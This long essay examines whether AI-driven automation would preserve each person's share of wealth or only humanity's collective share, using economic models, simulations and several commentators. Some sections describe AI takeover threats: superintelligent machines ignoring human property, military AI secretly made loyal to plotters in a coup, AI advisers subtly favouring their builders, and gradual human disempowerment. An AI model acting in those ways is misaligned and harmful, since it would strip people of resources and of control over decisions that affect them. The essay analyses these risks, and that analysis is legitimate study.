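Trammell and Patel compare this to a small group of people who own all the oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new oasis earns more. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises. The owners then earn less in total than when they started, and the benefit goes to everyone who uses water.

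Economists measure how easily firms can replace workers with machines by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. With technology held fixed, multiplying the amount of capital per worker by *m* multiplies the ratio of capital income to wages by

*m*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>

Suppose capital receives 40% of income and the capital stock then doubles. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio of capital income to wages halves and the capital share falls to 25%. If σ is 2, the exponent is one-half and the capital share rises to 49%. After ten doublings it would be 96%. Accumulation by the rich therefore limits further accumulation when σ is below 1 and reinforces it when σ is above 1.

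Evidence from the past strongly favours an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as we would expect if capital and labour are complements.

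None of these estimates comes from an economy where machines could do everything workers do. In such an economy, owners could add a robot to use each new tool, and robots could build more robots. Owners could keep adding capital without running short of labour, so the returns on capital need not fall much.

### Who owns the capital

If the capital share reached 100%, each person's income would depend on what they owned. Trammell and Patel give the US Gini coefficient as 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held their wealth in the same index fund covering all assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

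But people own different things. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers, and much of its value comes from being near other people, which may matter less when nobody commutes. Land might become valuable for solar panels and robot factories, but homeowners have little land for their money, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

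Company shares should benefit more from automation, and far fewer people own them in any quantity. Trammell and Patel give these figures for publicly traded stock in 2023:

| American households by wealth | Part of all publicly traded stock owned by households |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

Even if every household within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90. Holdings within the groups are unequal, which makes the coefficient higher.

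Companies that don't trade publicly have still fewer owners. Their share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of assets such as secret technology, which outsiders find hard to value and which lose value if a firm describes them publicly. Trammell sounded less worried in June 2026, in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. He pointed out that publicly traded companies still account for more than 80% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier in the long run.

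### How fast shares move apart

Trammell and Patel say that once nearly all income comes from capital, income inequality would settle at a high but stable level if everyone paid the same tax rate, avoided sudden losses, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. They give a Gini coefficient of 0.95 as an example. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

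We can write the last two conditions as a formula. Suppose someone's wealth *W* earns a return *r* each year, they save a fraction *s* of that return and spend the rest, and they have no wages, taxes or sudden losses. Their wealth then grows at the rate *s* × *r*, so after *t* years it is

*W*(*t*) = *W*(0) × exp(*s* × *r* × *t*)

Everyone keeps their share only if *s* × *r* is the same for everyone. Someone who saves 60% of a 15% return keeps pace with someone who saves 45% of a 20% return, because both fortunes grow at 9%.

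Small differences in *s* × *r* have large effects when returns are high. Suppose two people start with equal wealth and both earn a 20% return each year. The first saves 90% of the return and the second saves 50%, so their wealth grows at 18% and 10% a year.

| Years | First owner's wealth (start = 1) | Second owner's wealth (start = 1) | First owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
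| 10 | 6 | 2.7 | 69% |
| 25 | 90 | 12 | 88% |
| 50 | 8,103 | 148 | 98% |

The second owner saves half of their income, which is far more than most people save today, and becomes 148 times richer. Their share still falls from 50% to 2%. If returns were 2% instead of 20%, the same difference in saving would take 500 years to have this effect.

Under the formula, high savers gain share whether or not they start out rich. If C saved 90% and A only 50%, with the same 20% return, C would overtake A in 33 years even if C started with a fourteenth as much. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to concentrate because rich people have historically saved a larger fraction of their income and earned more on each dollar. Some investments have fixed costs that only rich investors can easily cover, and fast-growing private companies often admit only large investors. AI could narrow the gap in returns by pooling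 small savings, but Trammell and Patel don't expect poor investors ever to earn higher returns than rich ones.

People with equal saving and equally good advisers can also end up with unequal wealth if they take different risks. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 50% each year. Its average return is 5%, but someone who puts all their money into it and has one good year and one bad one ends up with 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 of what they started with. Someone who invests only a sixth of their money each year ends up with 1.1 × 0.917 = 1.008. A sixth is exactly the share given by the Kelly rule, a formula that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, the people who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything eventually. An AI adviser could explain this to C, but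 C might reasonably prefer to take less risk.

Past fortunes also faded because new entrepreneurs displaced old money, but in Trammell and Patel's scenario the entrepreneurs are machines that existing owners can buy and bequeath. If an heir squandered everything, neither they nor their descendants could earn it back by working, so Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that limit spending. As in Christiano's 2014 essay, the winners are the very patient, but differences in returns and attitudes to risk narrow the group further.

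Nations would face similar pressures. For the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of workers who became much more productive with better equipment. If robots can work anywhere, having many workers is no longer an advantage. Trammell and Patel say countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they began with. Natural resources would help a few countries, but they account for only about 5% of world income.

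### Premises that critics dispute

In *Dos Capital* (January 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that all this follows from its premises, calling the inference "basic math", but he lists several premises that Trammell and Patel left unstated and finds them absurd. He argues that if AI systems can own property, the ones instructed to maximize their returns will end up with most of it. He also sees little reason to expect superintelligent machines to respect human property at all. Either outcome would make humanity's share fall along with C's, so his criticism gives no reason to expect individual shares to hold.

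He also doubts that unequal shares would matter much if everyone were rich. He would be happy with a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if somebody else owned galaxies. This is a reason not to mind losing one's share, and the second owner in the table might accept it.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes a different step. He finds it plausible that AI will make workers easier to replace and so raise the capital share, but he thinks a rise to 100% needs much stronger assumptions. Either machines must become perfect substitutes for people, so that it never makes sense to hire a human, or capital must grow without limit, so that its income dwarfs the wages people still earn.

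The second possibility requires σ to be above 1 and the return on capital to stay high enough that people keep adding capital forever. In Albrecht's calculation, savers want perhaps 3% a year for postponing their spending, and they also have to replace machines that wear out or become obsolete. When progress is fast, a processor might lose 30% of its value in a year because next year's model is better, so new machines would have to bring in about 33% of their cost each year. If the return ever drops below that, accumulation stops, and the capital share might settle at 70% or 80%.

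Whether Albrecht's 33% target is hard to meet depends on how quickly machines can reproduce. If a set of robots can build a complete copy of itself, including everything in the supply chain, in two years, it produces 50% of its own value a year, well above the target. If copying takes four years, it produces 25%, which is too little. Obsolescence may also be less of an obstacle than he suggests, because the progress that makes this year's processor lose value lets next year's savings buy more computing power.

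C's share of income would fall even if Albrecht is right. At a capital share of 80%, C would receive 5% of the capital income and a third of the wages, or about 11% of all income, compared with 22% today. But C would still have a wage to save from, and so would be much better off than in the scenario Trammell and Patel describe.

A finite amount of capital doesn't guarantee stable ownership, either. In Albrecht's model, all savers are equally patient, and they stop accumulating capital when the return is just high enough for them to keep what they have. If some savers are more patient than others, the return can settle at a level that is high enough only for the most patient. Everyone else would then spend down their capital, and their shares would shrink even though the economy had stopped growing.

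### Paying for a human being

Wages could also survive because buyers value some goods and services partly because a human was involved. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls these the relational sector. In the June 2026 discussion with Patel and Trammell, he gave the example of a doctor. Machines could do the paperwork and make the diagnosis, but patients might pay extra for a person to deliver the news and support them.

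Imas described an experiment in which people paid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued it much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, but the price of the AI-made one did not change. Imas takes this as evidence that buyers want a connection with the artist, not just a rare object. The result also suggests that the premium for human work is limited, since much of it disappeared once the artist's work went to hundreds of people.

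Trammell gives a surprisingly strong argument for Imas's side. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, supposes that people get satisfaction from machine-made goods *K* and human services *L* according to

*u* = 10(1 − e<sup>−*K*</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−*L*</sup>)

However much people consume, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only up to 1, so nobody here has a strong taste for human services. But the number of humans is limited, while machines keep multiplying. Prices follow the value of one more unit, which is 10e<sup>−*K*</sup> for machine-made goods and e<sup>−*L*</sup> for human services. If *L* stays at 1, spending divides as follows:

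| Machine-made goods *K* | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human services |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 5 | 48% | 52% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

Machine-made goods become so plentiful that an additional one is nearly worthless, and people spend almost all their money on each other's labour. Labour's share of income rises towards 100%, even though machines provide most of the satisfaction people get from what they consume.

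Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall, mainly because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Today the arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of US GDP, and its wages less than 0.6%. Human services also take time to enjoy, so they compete with other uses of people's time. Trammell thinks machine-made entertainment may become good enough that many people would not choose the human version even if it were free.

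Unequal saving strengthens his case. Some people will soon have all the machine-made goods they want, but others will always want more, because they want to settle space, create happy artificial minds or be the richest person alive. The second group will save more and, by the formula above, eventually own most of the wealth. The labour share will then depend on what this group buys, which is capital. Trammell writes that, in principle, two people competing to own the most could drive the capital share to 100%. Wages and the distribution of wealth therefore affect each other.

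Imas replied that people don't usually want wealth for its own sake. Rich industrialists wanted admiration, so they eventually spent their money on libraries and other public gifts. He added that returns on capital would fall if most people had enough capital, which would encourage the rich to spend. Trammell answered that a few people have always wanted to accumulate wealth without limit, but they died and left their money to heirs or foundations that spent it. Imas accepted that his argument would change a good deal if people lived forever.

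Imas makes no forecast, because he thinks nobody has the necessary data. Even a high labour share wouldn't necessarily protect C, who keeps a share of income only if people want to pay C in particular. If buyers want a few celebrated performers, total wages could stay high while most people's wages shrink relative to the economy.

### What formal models find

Economists had linked automation to unequal wealth before this debate. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) begins with a standard model in which everyone is equally patient and earns the same return. The model does not determine who owns what, so the initial distribution of wealth can persist. That would preserve each person's share, as the individual reading claims, but it depends on people being alike in every way that affects how fast their wealth grows.

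Moll and colleagues then add what they call dissipation shocks. In any year, each household has some chance of losing its whole fortune and having to start again from its wages. The risk discourages saving, so capital stays scarcer and the return on it rises above the rate that would just compensate people for waiting. The extra return is

chance of a shock × aversion to uneven spending × capital share

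where the capital share is net of depreciation. If a fortune has a 2% chance of vanishing each year and the second factor is 2, the extra return is 0.8 percentage points at a capital share of 20% and 2.4 points at 60%. Automation raises the capital share, so households that avoid the shocks get richer faster.

The result is a stable distribution with a few very large fortunes at the top. Moll and colleagues measure inequality at the top with a number that is closer to 1 when concentration is greater. In their simplest model, this number equals the net capital share, which is about 0.2. Actual inequality is far higher, at around 0.7, so they add risky investments that make some people rich quickly. In this extended model, the automation of routine jobs since 1980 raises the measure for income from 0.54 to 0.65, about three-quarters of the increase that other economists have estimated for the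 United States. The richest tenth of the top 1% would then receive about 45% of the top 1%'s income, up from about 35%.

In this model, the distribution of wealth stays the same in the long run, but every family eventually loses its fortune and others take its place. The model therefore supports neither the individual reading nor a permanent elite. But the newly poor can recover only because they still have wages. If full automation eliminated wages, a family that lost everything would have nothing to start again with.

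*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026), a more recent simulation, also includes forces that limit inequality. It gives households different returns on their wealth, with a typical spread of 5 percentage points. A household with unusually high returns loses about half of that advantage after eight years. Without a wealth tax, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63 and the richest 1% own about 24%, which is less unequal than the United States today. The coefficient settles there partly because wage earners keep buying shares and poor newcomers replace households that die. Trammell and Patel expect automation to weaken both effects, so the simulation doesn't refute them, but it does show how much their forecast depends on fortunes lasting after their founders die.

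Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, also uses a simulation to compare countries that own AI companies with countries that pay foreign ones. When a country pays foreign companies, AI fees flow abroad each year, and foreigners use them to buy local assets until they own about 70% of the country's capital. That figure assumes AI companies' part of the economy stays fixed. If it grows, foreigners end up owning nearly all of the capital. Humans still own everything in the simulation, but a country without its own AI companies can lose most of its share to one that has them, even if its citizens save diligently.

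### What data would show who is right

The labour share is an unreliable early signal. Dollars & Sense's *The Plutonomy—AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis* (2026) reports that US workers' share of national income was at a record low by the second quarter of 2026, which fits the prediction of a falling labour share. But Imas warns that changes in accounting rules over recent decades may explain much of the apparent decline. A moderate fall also wouldn't contradict Albrecht, who doubts that the share will fall to zero.

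A more direct measure is what Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* calls the network-adjusted private capital share. It is the share of each dollar spent on a good that ultimately goes to capital rather than labour, after counting labour throughout the supply chain, including the work of making the machines and their parts. Trammell says this share has been stable at about 50% for American computers and electronics. If it rose towards 100% in the industries that make robots and processors, machines could be made with almost no human labour, and σ would probably be rising above 1. If it then stayed near 100% while returns fell below Albrecht's hurdle, accumulation would stop, and the capital share of the whole economy could still settle well below 100%.

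Imas wants surveys that offer people the same service with and without a person in each role, and measure how much extra they will pay for the person. Patel pointed out that nobody can ask about products that don't exist yet. Researchers could partly address this by repeating the surveys every year to see whether people still pay extra for a human doctor or tutor as the machine versions improve.

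Even a complete record of the Gini coefficient couldn't show whether individuals keep their shares. The record would be the same whether the same families stayed rich for a century or, as in the model by Moll and colleagues, families constantly changed places. Researchers would need to follow the same people and their heirs for decades and record what they earn on their wealth, how much of those earnings they save, and how often they lose everything.

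## Whether only the individual reading entrenches inequality

Most people who worry about entrenched inequality would prefer that different families were richest at different times, even if the Gini coefficient stayed the same for a century. They would worry most if C's descendants stayed at the bottom and could do nothing about it.

### Three kinds of entrenchment

*Frozen shares* means every holder's fraction of the total stays the same. *Fixed ranks* means the order of holders stays the same, although the gaps between them can change. *Lost means* is the disappearance of the ways people can change the distribution, such as saving from a wage, founding a company, voting for a tax, striking or, as a last resort, revolting.

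Frozen shares always bring fixed ranks, but ranks can stay fixed while shares change. If A goes from 70 units to 90, B from 25 to 8 and C from 4 to 1, the ranks stay the same but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.44 to 0.60. Lost means can occur without frozen shares or fixed ranks. People could lose every way of changing the distribution while it kept changing, for instance because A saved more than B and C. Shares could also stay frozen for a hundred years because voters who could tax A at any time chose not to.

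People also don't lose the means of change just because someone holds a great deal of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated power has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

| | Frozen shares | Fixed ranks | Lost means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person keeps their share | Always | Always | Not necessarily |
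| Humanity keeps its share | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

The table supports the view that only the individual reading entrenches inequality. Humanity can keep its 99% while A, B and C swap places every decade or become equal. People who want humanity to keep its share relative to AI systems therefore don't have to defend today's distribution of wealth.

Whether the individual reading also makes the distribution harder to change depends on what it protects C's share from. The strategy-stealing argument is about competition. If C's AI is as good as A's, C won't fall behind in business, but voters could still tax A. A stronger guarantee that also protected everyone's holdings from voters would remove one of the main ways of changing the distribution.

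The collective reading does fix one division, between humans and AI systems. Someone who thinks AI systems might come to deserve resources of their own could call that entrenchment. In his 2014 essay, Christiano admitted that it is tempting to be cosmopolitan about machines owning much of the future, but pointed out that this generosity is itself a human preference, which we have no more reason to expect from machines than from bacteria or corporations. That is a good reason for people to be careful about giving up resources, but it doesn't settle whether AI systems could deserve any.

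### People who start with nothing

If everyone keeps their share, nobody can take C's 4 units. But a fourth person, D, who owns nothing, would continue to own nothing. People in debt would do even worse. Someone who owes 0.1 units has a share of −0.1%. If that share stays constant while the world's resources grow tenfold, the debt grows to 1 unit, and under full automation the debtor has no wages to repay it.

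Everyone born after the transition also starts with nothing, unless somebody gives them something. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander imagines a future population of 8 billion immortal people who were alive before the transition and 92 billion born later. If the 8 billion all started with the same wealth and each kept their share, 8% of the population would own everything, and the Gini coefficient would be 0.92. Frozen shares can therefore produce extreme inequality from an equal start, just because the population grows.

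A basic income might not help the newcomers much. Alexander supposes that everyone gets $50,000 a year and that investments grow a thousandfold in one year early in the transition. Someone who invested half their first payment that year would have $25 million by the end of it. People born centuries later would still get $50,000 a year, so he suspects the most interesting inequality might be between generations rather than between today's rich and poor.

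Inheritance doesn't necessarily equalize wealth either. If A has four children and each of them has four, sixteen grandchildren share A's 70 units and get about 4.4 each. But if C's family grows just as quickly, C's grandchildren get 0.25 units each, and A's are still 17.5 times richer. Large families reduce relative inequality only if the rich have more children than the poor. Alexander thinks some rich people might have thousands of children, but he doubts it would matter much, because other rich people wouldn't divide their fortunes.

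### When money can buy talent

The individual reading at least protects each person from losing their share, whereas the collective reading is satisfied even in the one-owner world, where humanity still has 99%. People who settle for the collective reading to avoid freezing today's inequality could end up with greater inequality, so it matters how likely a few people are to capture everything.

Rudolf Laine, who wrote the No Set Gauge essay that Alexander was answering, argues that AI able to replace human labour would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched. At present, it is surprisingly hard to buy talent. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000 and started his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before SpaceX. Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX got far ahead of it. Talented people are rare, outsiders struggle to recognize them, and many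 won't simply work for whoever pays the most. But people can copy a talented AI, so anyone who can afford enough computers can have as much talent as they want.

Newcomers with little money could then no longer beat rich incumbents by being better at something. People's ranks would stop changing, and C's share could shrink if the best AI were too expensive for small owners. Humanity's share wouldn't shrink, because the winners and losers are all people.

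Laine also argues that governments would have less reason to care about their citizens. Industrial states have needed skilled workers and prosperous consumers, and citizens could strike or refuse to fight. If AI does the work and the fighting, governments no longer depend on their citizens for either. This threatens humanity's share as well as C's, because competing states would have an incentive to spend less on people and more on the AI systems that keep them competitive.

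In a note he added to the essay, Laine said many readers had wrongly taken inequality between people to be his main concern. He was more worried about humanity's collective position, human agency and the potential for social change. So although the essay prompted the complaint about permanently unequal shares, it is mainly a warning that people could lose the means to change society, and Laine wouldn't be reassured to hear that humanity's share could in principle be divided equally.

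### How a few people could take everything

*Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours article by Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might come to make all the important decisions about the future. Large projects currently need many willing workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. A group with enough AI workers could carry out projects of that size without persuading anyone to join.

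Hadshar's most direct mechanism is a coup. Developers might train military AI systems to obey a head of state rather than the law, or secretly make them loyal to a company's leaders. Someone could also hack the systems. She notes that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that only ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such small forces can succeed when the rest of the army doesn't intervene, and AI might help plotters keep it from intervening.

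A coup of this kind threatens B's and C's shares but not humanity's, provided that the AI systems obey the plotters. If they don't, the AI systems could end up in control instead, and A would lose everything along with B and C. Hadshar points out that fear of this might deter some plotters. Alignment therefore protects humanity's share but also makes a coup less risky for the people planning it.

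A country or company could also outgrow everyone else. Suppose a country with half the world's output grows by 30% a year and the rest of the world by 5%. After 22 years, the country has more than 99% of the total. Again, humanity's share is unaffected. Hadshar thinks this is possible but hard. The country would have to start with more than half of world output, which is at least twice what any country has now. It would have to give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. Its leaders would also set an example that a faction inside the country could follow later.

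Hadshar's remaining mechanism is interference with what people know. For example, if C relies on an AI adviser that subtly favours the company that built it, C may not notice that power is shifting, or may believe the shift is for the best. This makes the other mechanisms harder to resist, even though it doesn't take anything from C directly.

The outcome might not feel like a loss. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and people are happy because they are getting richer. They vote for whichever candidate offers them the most, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and what to invest in. C could still own 4% of the world's wealth. The individual reading would then be true of wealth but not of flexible influence, because C would no longer have a say in the decisions that mattered.

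Extreme concentration would also be hard to reverse. Strikes would have no effect if nobody needed workers, and an uprising would face an automated army. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died or a foreign power intervened, but AI systems could preserve a dead leader's aims, and a single world power would have no foreign rivals. All three kinds of entrenchment could occur while humanity kept its entire share of resources.

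Hadshar considers this likely enough to be very concerning but far from certain. AI progress might not give any one developer a lasting lead, and competition might keep good models available to ordinary customers. Most people with power would also lose out if one small group took over, so they have a reason to prevent it. This is encouraging for C, though it depends on them realizing what is happening in time.

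### When nobody needs people's work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity's share could fall even if every AI system did what its operator asked. They say economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions can't function without human work. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of output and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

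As AI takes over this work, companies that insist on human approval for every decision lose business to companies that don't. Governments face the same pressure from their rivals. People might still own the companies and hold the offices, but they would understand and direct less of what happened. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version *relative disempowerment*, in which people get richer while their influence over the economy shrinks. In the severe version, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run activities outbid them.

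This threatens both readings. C loses influence along with everyone else, and A's 70 units may not help much. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, and they still lost power to entrepreneurs. If the same happens to A, A's rank isn't fixed, but C doesn't benefit if the new entrepreneurs are AI systems.

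Even an equal division could leave people without the means to change anything. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives A, B and C the same income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the government then has economic leverage over people who have none over it. The Gini coefficient for income is 0, but only as long as the government chooses to keep the payments equal.

*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI, compares this with states that rely on oil revenue and so need their citizens less. The comparison is useful but overstated. The paper describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, but it was already one before it found oil. That fits the paper's recommendation that governments pass the necessary tax laws while they still depend on their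 citizens.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, disputes that people would lose control in this way, because humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but they think votes will matter less once politicians rely on AI systems to write laws and interpret existing ones. The disagreement is therefore about how much influence a vote gives people who have no other bargaining power.

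Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In their account, society slides towards disaster with hardly any organized opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think is coming, just as depositors who believe a healthy bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The largest upheaval might therefore come before AI can do all human work. Workers who expected to lose their bargaining power could use it while they still had it, by striking or demanding a share of AI companies.

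This is a good reason to think people would resist losing the means of change, but it doesn't show that they would win. Jedlička himself expects a wide range of possible outcomes, including some that societies get locked into. Resistance also has to come early enough, since threatening to strike only works while employers need workers.

Humanity's share and equality among humans can also move in opposite directions. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a world in which AI systems respect human property but accumulate capital of their own. The AI economy grows so fast that the human part becomes a tiny fraction of the total. Inequality among humans rises at first but may then fall, because the human economy keeps growing at its old pace and still needs human work. In the example, the AI systems might end up with 97% and A, B and C with 1% each. Neither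 reading would then be true, even though the three people would have equal shares.

### Keeping a share in a lottery

Christiano suggests that people could use lotteries to concentrate influence. Someone who enters such a lottery can keep their share in one sense and lose it in another. Suppose A, B and C put all their units, 99 in total, into one pot, and each gets one ticket per unit.

| | A | B | C | Humanity |
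|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units before the draw | 70 | 25 | 4 | 99 |
| Chance of winning | 70.7% | 25.3% | 4.0% | |
| Expected units | 70 | 25 | 4 | 99 |
| Units if A wins | 99 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Units if C wins | 0 | 0 | 99 | 99 |

Suppose three people make up all of humanity and pool their 99 units in a lottery. One person wins everything, and each person's chance of winning is proportional to what they put in. Before the draw, each person's expected holding equals their contribution. After the draw, nobody has kept their original share, since the winner has gained and the other two have lost everything. Humanity still has 99 units, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.44 to 0.67 whoever wins.

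Arguments for stable shares are often about expected shares. Taylor's theorem guarantees a coalition's share only in expectation, and Christiano adds the same qualification to his simple model of capital accumulation. Such a guarantee still allows one person to end up with everything.

The same thing can happen without a lottery. Suppose that once a year, two of the three people toss a fair coin for 1 unit, and anyone who runs out of units stops playing. No toss changes anyone's expected holding, but eventually one person has all 99 units. C ends up with either 99 units or none, and the expected value of C's final holding is still 4, so C's chance of ending up with everything is 4 in 99, the same as in the lottery.

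One holder would end up with everything after 2,130 tosses on average, because each toss raises the sum of the three squared holdings by an average of 2, and that sum has to rise from 5,541 to 9,801. Without wages to start again from, anyone who loses everything stays out permanently. The process would take an average of 2,130 years at one toss a year, or about 178 years at one a month, and larger stakes would shorten it further.

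Christiano considers random losses in his 2014 essay and concludes that they don't change much. If the world grows by 2% a year but accidents destroy 1% of everything each year, the net growth rate is about 1%. This works for each person if everybody loses 1%, but not if the losses fall on only some people. If there are many owners with equal holdings, and each has a 1% chance every year of losing everything, the total loss is about the same, but after a century only 37% of the owners have anything left, and each of them has about 2.7 times their original share. Owners could prevent this by insuring one another, so that everyone lost 1% a year. The individual reading therefore depends on whether insurance is available as well as on how good people's AI systems are.

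Most people would dislike such a gamble, but some would have no reason to. If A wants to build as many happy cities as possible on distant planets, and twice the resources mean twice the cities, A has no reason to prefer a guaranteed 70 units to a 70.7% chance of 99. Giving A, B and C one ticket each would make their chances equal, but two of them would still end up with nothing.

### Floors and ceilings

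The collective reading could also entrench inequality. It permits a takeover by a single owner, which people may be unable to undo if they no longer earn wages. A world where A, B and C are frozen at 70, 25 and 4 is better for C than one where they are frozen at 99, 0 and 0. Rejecting the individual reading because it protects A's fortune would also remove the protection it offers C.

The reply is that an argument can be compatible with an outcome without causing it. Arguing that aligned AI lets humanity keep its share would not make a coup or an economic takeover more likely, and people can accept that argument while also supporting limits on how much any one person, company or government controls. The reply is correct, but those limits have to come from something other than the argument, since humanity could keep 99% of resources while some people get none.

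Using the individual reading as a safeguard would also fix everyone's share in place. All the shares add up to 100%, so if nobody's share can fall, nobody's can rise. Suppose A has 70%, B has 25% and C has 4%. Guaranteeing everyone's share would stop A from taking any of C's, but it would also stop C from ever catching up.

They can answer by weakening the requirement. Suppose the rule is that nobody may lose more than half of their present share, and the rogue AI stays at 1%.

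| | Share now | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 35% | 84.5% |
| B | 25% | 12.5% | 62% |
| C | 4% | 2% | 51.5% |

C now has some protection and could still become the richest of the three. A's fortune can be taxed, but not entirely confiscated. This rule gives up the individual reading's claim that everyone keeps their share, but it preserves much of what made that claim attractive to small owners. It still doesn't protect D, because D owns nothing and half of that is zero. To protect D, the minimum can't depend on what people already own, and somebody else has to give D that amount first.

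## Whether humanity's share could still be divided anew

To give D a share without losing anything to rogue AI systems, people could use aligned AI to protect humanity's 99% and leave the division of that 99% to politics.

### The case for the mixed position

A, B, C and D would all lose from an AI takeover, so they have reason to cooperate against it even if they disagree about who should own what. If they insisted on agreeing about fair shares first, the AI might take over while they were still arguing. Mistakes about the division are also easier to correct than a takeover, at least while elections work, because voters can lower a tax they set too high. People who have lost most of the world's resources to an AI may never get them back.

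Suppose the four people vote to put half of what each owns into a fund that belongs to all of them equally. The fund receives 49.5 units, or about 12.4 for each person.

| | Units before | Units after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 47.4 |
| B | 25 | 24.9 |
| C | 4 | 14.4 |
| D | 0 | 12.4 |
| Humanity | 99 | 99 |
| Rogue AI | 1 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient among the four people | 0.58 | 0.29 |

Inequality halves and the rogue AI gains nothing.

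Christiano suggests taxing savers and dividing a coalition's gains equitably. Both ideas fit this position, and people could combine them. In his example, an AI saves everything while people save a tenth. People could bring the AI's part of all savings back down to 1% by taxing all saving at the very high rate of 89% and investing the proceeds for themselves. If everyone owned an equal part of that investment, D would get a share too.

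The weak point is the word "majority", because B, C and D outnumber A three to one in an election, but A holds 70 of the 99 human units and is the majority in a contest of resources. Christiano's argument is about resources, so it gives no reason to expect that three poorer people could make A give up any. The mixed position needs institutions that count people instead of units, and it needs A's AI systems to obey those institutions.

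### Why redistribution might get easier

Trammell and Patel think that full automation should make redistribution easier for as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage them to work hard and start companies. That reason disappears once machines do both. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects a similar change. WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* quotes him as writing that the main challenge will be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits" rather than encouraging growth.

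People also tend to think that income from capital, especially inherited capital, is less deserved than wages. Trammell and Patel suggest that a state could therefore radically equalize capital income without setting a precedent for violating personal rights more generally. In one survey, 69% of Americans supported forcing AI companies to give half of their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

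The point about incentives applies to work but not to saving. People would still have to save for the stock of machines to grow, and Trammell and Patel accept that discouraging saving would do more harm than it does today. Long-run growth now comes mainly from better technology. If it came from accumulating capital, a lower saving rate would permanently reduce the growth rate.

### Why it might get harder

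Capital can move between countries more easily than workers can. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax rate. The investor leaves existing machines in place but makes all new investments in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital. If capital earns 100%, it takes a year at most. The shift is even faster if the old machines wear out quickly.

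Factories also need workers today, which limits where owners can build them. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, including international waters and outer space, where no country collects taxes.

Tax havens are mostly small today because a country's economy can't grow far beyond what its population can produce, so larger countries can easily put pressure on them. In 2010, the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America. Such pressure would be harder to apply if havens didn't need people to grow. Suppose a haven starts with 1% of the world's capital and grows by 40% a year while everyone else grows by 20%. After about 30 years it has more capital than the rest of the world combined and can threaten larger countries itself.

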